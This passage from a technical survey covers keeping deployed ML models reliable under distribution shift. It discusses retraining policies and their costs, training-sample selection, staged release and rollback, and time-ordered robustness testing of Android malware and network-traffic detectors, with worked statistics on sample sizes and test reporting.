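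### Schedules, alarms and continuous updating

When outcomes arrive steadily, developers can retrain a model on a schedule, retrain it after an alarm, or update it continuously. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 runs on simulated data, network intrusion records and loan records. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings, and a new model took effect only after a delay. An error alarm triggered retraining when recent errors exceeded a fixed threshold. A drift alarm, ADWIN, triggered it when the average error differed significantly between older and newer records. The table shows percentage accuracy after the data changed.

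| Between retrainings | Data | No retraining | Schedule | Error alarm | Drift alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model frozen | Simulated | 50.5 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| Model frozen | Intrusion | 28.7 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| Model frozen | Loans | 48.9 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Updated after every record | Simulated | 77.4 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Updated after every record | Intrusion | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
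| Updated after every record | Loans | 71.5 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |

When the model was updated after every record, the choice of retraining policy made almost no difference. With a frozen model, retraining on a schedule did best on average. The error alarm often reacted to random fluctuations and used up its retrainings before the real change. Slower deployment improved its accuracy after sudden changes, from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the alarm could not start another retraining while one was under way. The drift alarm often missed gradual changes. When conditions kept alternating, both alarms did slightly better than the schedule on simulated data, but the difference could have been due to chance.

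Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In some runs, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but training and deployment took 520, so the system skipped every other retraining.

Continuous updating would have a smaller advantage in many real services than it had in these experiments. Dasari used a simple linear model, introduced some of the changes artificially, and supplied every label immediately after the prediction. A large neural network might respond differently to single-record updates. The manufacturer's detector could not be updated this way for most connections because nobody labels them. Continuous updating suits controllers such as PCC Vivace better because they get constant feedback.

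A forecaster can also use outcomes to correct its forecasts without changing its model. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) does this for mobile network traffic, using recent forecast errors. PID control, the method in its title, combines the latest error, the accumulated error and the change in error. If forecasts have been 10 units too low for an hour, the correction raises the next ones. This suits persistent errors, but the model does not learn a new relation between its inputs.

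### What retraining costs

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the decision as minimising

c × number of retrainings + e × number of errors

where c is the cost of one retraining and e the cost of one error. Suppose retraining costs 2,000 euros, an error costs one euro, and the service makes 10,000 predictions a day. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each day since the last retraining, the service makes 10 extra errors a day after one day, 20 after two, and so on. Retraining every T days then costs about 2,000/T + 5T euros a day, not counting the errors of a freshly trained model.

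| Retrain every | Retraining, euros a day | Extra errors, euros a day | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 2,000 | 5 | 2,005 |
| 7 days | 286 | 35 | 321 |
| 20 days | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 30 days | 67 | 150 | 217 |
| 90 days | 22 | 450 | 472 |

The best retraining interval is 20 days, but monthly retraining costs only 17 euros a day more. A rough estimate of how quickly the model ages is therefore often enough to choose an interval. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds that the cost of an old model depends on the cases people submit to it. A large change in a kind of traffic that the classifier rarely receives may not justify retraining.

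Alarms become more attractive when changes are sudden and rare. Suppose instead that a change occurs every 200 days on average and adds 300 errors a day until the model learns from it. The best schedule is to retrain about every 52 days. The alarm triggers retraining five days after labels begin to reveal the change, but it also sometimes goes off when nothing has changed. The table gives the average cost in euros a day, assuming that retraining is instant and fully corrects for a change once labels reveal it.

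| Labels | False alarms | Schedule | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Every 100 days | 78 | 38 |
| Immediate | Every 25 days | 78 | 98 |
| 30 days late | Every 100 days | 123 | 83 |

Late labels add 45 euros a day to both policies, because neither can respond before the labels arrive, so the frequency of false alarms decides which is cheaper. That frequency may also help explain why studies disagree. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared a company's monthly retraining of its capacity forecasts with retraining after a drift alarm. Using the alarm saved updating time and usually had little effect on accuracy. In a simulation, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) also found that error-triggered retraining balanced cost and error better. In Dasari's runs, however, false alarms used up a small fixed allowance. Regol and colleagues observe that methods based on detecting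 shift retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

### Which examples to learn from

The timing of retraining matters less if the new training data do not help. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) compared two versions of Fugu on the television streaming site Puffer over almost 900 days, one retrained daily on random recent samples and one never retrained. Daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced stalling by about 4%. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the one never retrained, and in other months twice as much.

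The researchers attribute this to the random samples, which contain many similar, ordinary downloads and few unusual ones. Their alternative, Memento, groups similar samples into batches and estimates how dense each region of the data is. When its memory is full, it is more likely to discard batches from dense regions. It retrains the model only when the stored data cover enough new regions.

In nine months on Puffer, Memento retrained seven times and stalled 14% less than the version without retraining, with picture quality only 0.13% lower. The two versions streamed ten years of video in total. If each served half of that, the uncertainty in the original Puffer trial suggests a margin of roughly 9% to 15% on each stall figure. The 14% reduction in stalling is therefore promising but uncertain, while the reduction in retraining is much clearer.

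Choosing how far back to look involves a compromise. Suppose a program estimates the delay of a link by averaging its last n measurements. The measurements have a standard deviation of σ, and the true delay rises by δ with each one. The expected squared error is about

σ²/n + (δn/2)²

With σ = 10 milliseconds and δ = 0.01, this is 10.0 for a window of 10 measurements, 1.2 for 126, and 25.1 for 1,000. The best window is about 126, because a shorter one gives noisier estimates and a longer one gives more outdated estimates. If the delay rose ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 585.

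A short window can also cause forgetting, the loss of skills learned from earlier data. If a factory runs a special backup every three months, a detector trained on the latest month may flag the next backup as theft. Keeping some older examples helps, but if the meaning of an input has changed, those examples train the model to give the wrong answer. Dietmüller and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are hard to detect, and that a mistake may discard rare examples that are hard to replace. In their tests, keeping mainly the samples with the largest errors improved the model on unusual downloads but made it forget how to handle ordinary ones.

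Late labels make the newest part of any training window incomplete. If labels take 30 days and developers retrain every 30 days, the deployed model's newest labelled training data are between 30 and 60 days old. The delay may also differ between classes. Analysts might confirm an attack within hours but count a connection as benign only after a month without complaints. A training set built from all the labels available today would then contain recent attacks but no recent benign traffic. Developers can avoid this by holding back each period's data until both kinds of label are complete.

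The model's decisions also affect which labels it receives, since analysts who investigate only alarms never correct its misses. Checking unflagged connections at random would reveal some misses, but analysts would have to check many connections to find each one. Suppose a million unflagged connections include 200 attacks. Checking 1,000 at random would find 0.2 attacks on average. If 150 of the attacks are among the 10,000 connections with scores just below the threshold, checking a random 500 of those would find 7.5 on average. Each checked connection should then count 20 times in training to represent its group. The manufacturer would still need some random checks elsewhere, because the other 50 attacks have lower scores.

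### Staged release and rollback

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, for example because of wrong labels or a software error. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of models that predict network performance, says operators need A/B tests, canary deployments and reliable rollback. It also notes that few studies cover maintenance, and that those usually rely on controlled environments. These safeguards are therefore better established in engineering practice than in experiments on network models.

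A canary deployment gives the new model a small share of the work first. If a service handles a million connections a day and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, a full release causes 20,000 extra errors a day, while a release to 1% of connections causes 200. An A/B test randomly assigns cases to the old or the new model, so that both face similar conditions. To detect a rise from 1% to 3% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing it, analysts need about 830 labelled records from each model. At 100 labels a day across both models, that takes about 17 days. A video service can decide much sooner because it gets its outcomes within seconds.

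A small initial release, called a canary, can miss rare failures. If the new model fails badly on one connection in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a canary handling 10,000 connections will include no such failure. Developers therefore usually increase the new model's share of connections in steps. This gradual replacement keeps the old model in use for longer, and *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* counts it among the burdens of retraining.

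The two models may also affect each other when they share a network. An aggressive congestion controller may perform well on 1% of connections by taking capacity from the other 99%, an advantage that would disappear once every connection used it. Releasing the controller on a few separate links gives a fairer comparison if those links resemble the rest.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model when the new one does badly. Developers need to have saved that version with its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs. Bayram and Ahmed (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, also recommend keeping versions of the data, which helps developers remove records that a bad detector left mislabelled.

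A continuously updated model changes too often for every update to be staged. A service can instead save copies at regular intervals, compare the current model with a frozen one on a few cases, and restore a saved copy if the current model performs worse. RDumb's resets are a crude form of rollback that needs no labels, but they discard useful adaptation along with the errors. Rollback is also of limited use after a real change in the network, because the earlier model may not suit the new conditions.

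## How should robustness be tested before and after release?

A canary deployment limits the harm from a bad model, but some users are still harmed, so developers try to find a model's weaknesses before release. The table compares five kinds of test the insurer could run on its intrusion detector.

| Test | What developers can learn | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split of one collection | Whether the model learned the recorded traffic | Everything that differs outside the recording |
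| Later period | How fast the model ages on this network | Other networks, and changes that have not happened yet |
| Unseen network | How much accuracy the move costs | Which difference caused the loss, and whether a third network would be worse |
| Injected faults | The effect of one known fault | Faults nobody thought of, and how often each occurs |
| Live randomised trial | The effect on real users, including feedback | Rare events, people who have left, and later conditions |

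How strict even a random split between training and test data is depends on what the developers keep together. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) split *TrafficInstruct*, a dataset of 55,000 traffic records for ten tasks, by assigning each complete collection session to either the training or the test set. One session might be a single run of a malicious program that opens many connections. This is stricter than keeping each connection's packets together, but it does not replace a test on another network because both sets still come from the same laboratory set-ups.

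Injecting faults makes it easy to identify what caused a failure, but a fault's effect can depend on when it occurs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot arms, applies some of the same disturbances before a task and during it. One control policy succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the place for an object changed before the task, and in 29.2% when it changed during the task. When the camera changed instead, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of trials if the change came before the task and 60.8% if it came during it. The average result also depends on which faults the designers include. One fault in carrying out commands left fifteen of the seventeen policies with at most 5% success, but it was only one of 22 disturbances in the average. A factory where that fault occurs daily should give it far more weight.

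### TESSERACT's rules for time-ordered tests

Malware detection for Android phones has the longest record of tests over time, because a public archive, AndroZoo, holds millions of dated apps. Malicious apps come in families that share code. A random split puts relatives from the same family on both sides, while in use a detector also meets families that did not exist when it was trained. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

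1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Malicious and benign apps in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can separate them by age, for example by their use of functions that a newer version of Android introduced.
3. The share of malware in the test matches its estimated share in use, which was about 10% for Android.

Developers remain free to change the share of malware in the training data if that improves the detector.

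To summarise performance over time, the researchers divide the test period into N slots, usually months, and calculate a score f in each. The area under time, or AUT, is

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 in four successive months. Its AUT is (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.35) / 3, or 0.60. A detector with a steady F1 of 0.60 has the same AUT, although the first would be much better for anyone who can retrain every two months. Reports should therefore include the monthly scores as well as the AUT.

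The original experiment is old, but it changed how researchers in this field test. It used 129,728 apps, with those from 2014 for training and those from the next two years for testing. The table shows F1 scores for two well-known detectors when 10% of the apps in both the training and test data were malicious.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ten-fold split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
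| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A high share of malware in the data could hide this decline completely. When 90% of training and test apps were malicious, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, but a program that labeled every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

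The assumed share of malware also needs regular checking. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, list estimates for Android from about 6% to 16.3%. They kept 10% but warned against treating it as universal. In some other settings, such as desktop software downloads, most items are malicious.

### Fair tests that disagree

Time-ordered testing has since spread. A detector contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) ranks entries by their AUT on four test sets from 2020 to 2022, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. But a detector's score can still vary widely between datasets that follow the three rules. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two such datasets covering the same years. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.86 on one and 0.70 on the other, and the other four detectors showed similar gaps.

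One reason was that nearly all benign apps in the easier dataset came from Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the source. In a separate experiment without time order, the most advanced detector, HCC, had an F1 of 0.81 when it was trained and tested on Google Play apps. It scored 0.26 on apps from other markets, where flagging every app as malware would score 0.18. A copy trained on equal numbers of apps from Google Play and the other markets scored 0.78 on the other markets and 0.80 on Google Play, only 0.01 lower than the original.

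Many datasets order apps by the creation date stored in the file. These dates can also be misleading, because some malware with old creation dates entered the AndroZoo archive years later. When Chow and colleagues ordered apps by the date AndroZoo collected them, the performance of all five detectors declined more through 2017 and early 2018. The researchers recommend using publication dates from the app market where these exist.

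They also found what they call temporal luck. The table gives AUT on the harder dataset for detectors trained on one year and tested on the next. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features.

| Training year | Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | HCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
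| 2017 | 2018 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Researchers who tested only on 2017 would recommend DREBIN by a wide margin, while those who tested only on 2018 would reject it. Chow and colleagues therefore propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several training years. They rank HCC first overall, but HCC and DREBIN both average 0.70 across their four scores on this dataset.

### Twelve years of apps

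Two larger datasets allow researchers to test detectors over longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains 858,859. The teams overlap and both drew on AndroZoo, so the results are not independent. The table shows percentages for LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, except in the right-hand column, which is for a method that selects 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains on them.

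| Test data | LAMDA, F1 | LAMDA, malware missed | LAMDA, false alarms | McNdroid, F1 | McNdroid, F1 with monthly labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to training | 97.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 91.6 | 95.9 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 1.9 | 40.3 | 87.0 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 1.3 | 35.7 | 70.5 |

The old detectors failed by missing malware. Their false alarms on benign apps became slightly rarer, so an operator who monitored only the alarms could have overlooked the failure. Monthly labels helped greatly but were not enough on their own, since another adaptation method with the same number of labels scored only 20.6 for 2018–2025.

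Both datasets contain a larger share of malware than most estimates for real use. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign samples so that detectors would encounter many kinds of malware. At a natural malware share of 10%, the error rates measured on LAMDA would give an F1 of about 88 close to the training period and about 49 in 2018–2025. Natural shares would make the decline look smaller because they would lower the starting score much more than the final one.

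Some of the decline reflects deliberate evasion by malware authors, but ordinary software changed as well. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of benign apps moved further from their 2013 distribution than those of malware did. New malware families also explain only part of the decline. *AndroTruth* (2025) kept the set of families fixed and tested how well models classified samples by family. Scores on later years were still well below those from random splits.

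Language-model agents may lose accuracy more slowly as apps change, since they can examine what an app does without learning from old examples. In *Moirae* (2026), a system of such agents stayed between about 87% and 92% accurate on apps from 2017 to 2021, while CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. *MARD* (2026) makes a similar claim for another system of agents, but it reports 71.4% for CL-Malware in 2021, about ten points higher than in *Moirae*, so the size of the advantage depends on how the researchers set up the older detector. As with NetAgent, the language model's pre-training data may also include text about the test data, so TESSERACT's rule about dates should cover pre-training data as well as labelled examples.

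### WILDS and the line between familiar and shifted accuracy

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets with fixed divisions between training and test domains, such as different hospitals, wildlife cameras or years of satellite pictures. In one task, detecting tumours in tissue images, models trained in the ordinary way reached 93.2% accuracy on images from hospitals in the training data and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. Average accuracy is not enough, because a model can do much worse in some regions than in others. On satellite pictures from later years, accuracy was 53.0% overall but 32.3% in the worst region.

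Several later benchmarks focus on distribution shift over time. Wild-Time (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) covers five datasets with dates. AnoShift (Drăgoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) uses ten years of network traffic and separates test years near the training period from those far from it. Haque and colleagues adopted this division for LAMDA.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. On several image collections, including the satellite and wildlife data from WILDS, the points lay close to a straight line after the researchers stretched both axes near 0% and 100%. Every model lost accuracy on shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, so most apparent gains in robustness were gains in general accuracy.

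Effective robustness measures what remains after allowing for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

A positive value means that a model does better under the shift than other models with the same accuracy on familiar data. LIBERO-Pro2.0 reports enough results for a worked example. A straight line fitted to the results of its seventeen policies, without transforming the axes, predicts success under the shift as 0.84 times undisturbed success, minus 17.5 percentage points. The table applies this line to the disturbances introduced before the task.

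| Policy | Undisturbed success | Shifted success | Drop in points | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 25.1 | 35.9% | +2.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 63.8% | +7.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 38.2 | 63.8% | −4.9 |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 41.8 | 64.3% | −8.4 |

Of the seventeen policies, π0 had the smallest drop, but MolmoAct2 succeeded almost twice as often under the same disturbances. A system that scores poorly without a shift has less room to drop. For example, a classifier that guesses at random between two classes stays at 50% under any shift, so its drop is zero in both points and per cent. Users need the score under shift, and effective robustness helps researchers judge whether a training method did more than raise ordinary accuracy.

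The linear relation is sometimes weak. Across the seventeen policies the correlation was 0.89, but it fell to 0.64 without the two weakest, so undisturbed success is much less useful for choosing among the good ones. Miller and colleagues found the relation weaker for the tissue images and for some artificial corruptions. It can even reverse when a shortcut raises the score on familiar data but lowers it elsewhere, as colour does in the coloured-digits example.

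The two network-traffic detectors in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* tied on their home network, but on another network they differed by 25 points of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks and the share of benign flows that a detector classifies correctly. No line could have predicted that difference from equal home scores. Developers can use the line to check a claim about robustness only after they have tested many models on the new domain.

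### Correcting logs that an old controller shaped

These tests assume that the recorded data would have been the same whichever model was running. That holds for a detector that only labels apps, but not for a video controller, whose requests affect the speeds in its log.

In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) showed the effect with ten months of data from Puffer. They tried to use the logs of viewers with one algorithm, BOLA2, to predict how full viewers' buffers would be under another, the buffer-based algorithm BBA. Ordinary replay gave a distribution of buffer levels closer to BOLA2's than to BBA's, and so did a neural network trained to predict download times from the logs.

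CausalSim separates the measured speed m from the hidden condition of the connection, u, such as its capacity and competing traffic. With a for the controller's choice and o for the state of the player, the model is

m_t = F(a_t, u_t)

o_{t+1} = G(o_t, m_t, a_t)

To simulate a new controller, the program estimates u at each step of an old log, calculates the speed the new controller's choice would have achieved under the same u, and then updates the player's buffer.

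The log never records u, and it shows the result of only one choice at each moment. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate what is missing. Suppose one algorithm always requests small chunks and averages 3 megabits a second, while another always requests large ones and averages 8. Because the site assigned viewers at random, both groups had similar connections, so the difference must come from chunk size. If chunk size multiplies speed by a constant factor, a small chunk that arrived at 4.5 megabits a second would have arrived at 12 as a large one. Real algorithms vary their requests with the state of the connection, so CausalSim learns the relation with neural networks. It trains them so that the estimated conditions have the same distribution whichever algorithm produced the log.

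Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to choose better settings for BOLA1, an algorithm that had stalled much more than BBA on Puffer. Ordinary replay predicted that the new version would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but on the live site it stalled only 0.7 times as much, a 2.6-fold improvement on the original BOLA1.

CausalSim's predictions of stall rates were off by up to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay. Many rival algorithms differ by less than 28%, so developers can use the simulator to choose candidates but need a live trial to pick the best one. The method also requires data from an earlier randomised trial of sufficiently varied algorithms, and it assumes that an algorithm does not change the underlying conditions, which may be false once millions of viewers use it.

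### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks and a new version is supposed to complete 55%. Developers want an 80% chance of detecting this improvement (the test's power) and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of independent trials for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

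The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. They correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many trials.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If the two versions have different pass/fail results on 15% of tasks, about 460 tasks are enough.

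Trials that share a network are less informative than independent ones, since one bad link can spoil all of them. If developers run m trials on each network and the results within a network have a correlation ρ, they need

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many trials. With 20 trials per network and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each version needs about 3,040 trials on 152 networks. Adding trials on the same few networks soon stops helping. Under these assumptions, 50 networks per version can never provide more information than 1,000 independent trials, however long the test runs. The same problem affects LIBERO-Pro2.0, whose 335 test cases are variations on only eight tasks.

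Heavy-tailed outcomes raise the required sample size much further. Suppose 4% of video streams stall, all for the same length of time. Detecting a 10% reduction in average stalling from a new controller then requires about 38,000 independent streams per controller. If stall lengths vary, with a standard deviation twice their mean, the number rises to about 194,000. Puffer's wide uncertainty after years of streamed video is consistent with this. A live trial also measures only the people who take part, and users with poor connections may have left Puffer.

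### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a robustness claim only if the report gives the test conditions along with the score. The table, which uses invented figures, shows what a report on the insurer's detector might contain.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out domains | Two factories, neither used for training or for choosing settings |
| Natural class share | Attacks make up 0.1% of connections at both |
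| Worst-domain result | The detector caught 78% of attacks at factory A and 40% at factory B |
| Uncertainty | At factory B it caught 24 of 60 attacks, with a 95% interval of 29% to 53% |
| Age of the data | Training traffic from January to June, test traffic from September |
| Simple baseline | A list of known malicious addresses caught 35% at factory B with as many false alarms |

The meaning of a result depends on the baseline it is compared with. At factory B, the detector beat a simple list by five points, but with only 60 attacks, that lead could easily be chance. *TrafficInstruct* includes both a random forest and a baseline that always gives the most common answer, which makes it harder to mistake an easy task for a capable model.

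When attacks are rare, building a test set with their natural share takes a lot of labelling. If 0.1% of connections are attacks, developers must label about 60,000 randomly chosen connections to find 60 attacks. They can instead collect extra attacks, measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and calculate precision for the natural share. This works if the extra attacks resemble those that occur in use, so the test report should say where they came from.

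Developers should report a separate uncertainty estimate for the worst-domain result, because the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If a detector truly caught 60% of attacks at each of 20 factories, and each factory supplied 60 attacks, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 48%. Developers should test the worst factory again on new data before concluding that it differs from the others.
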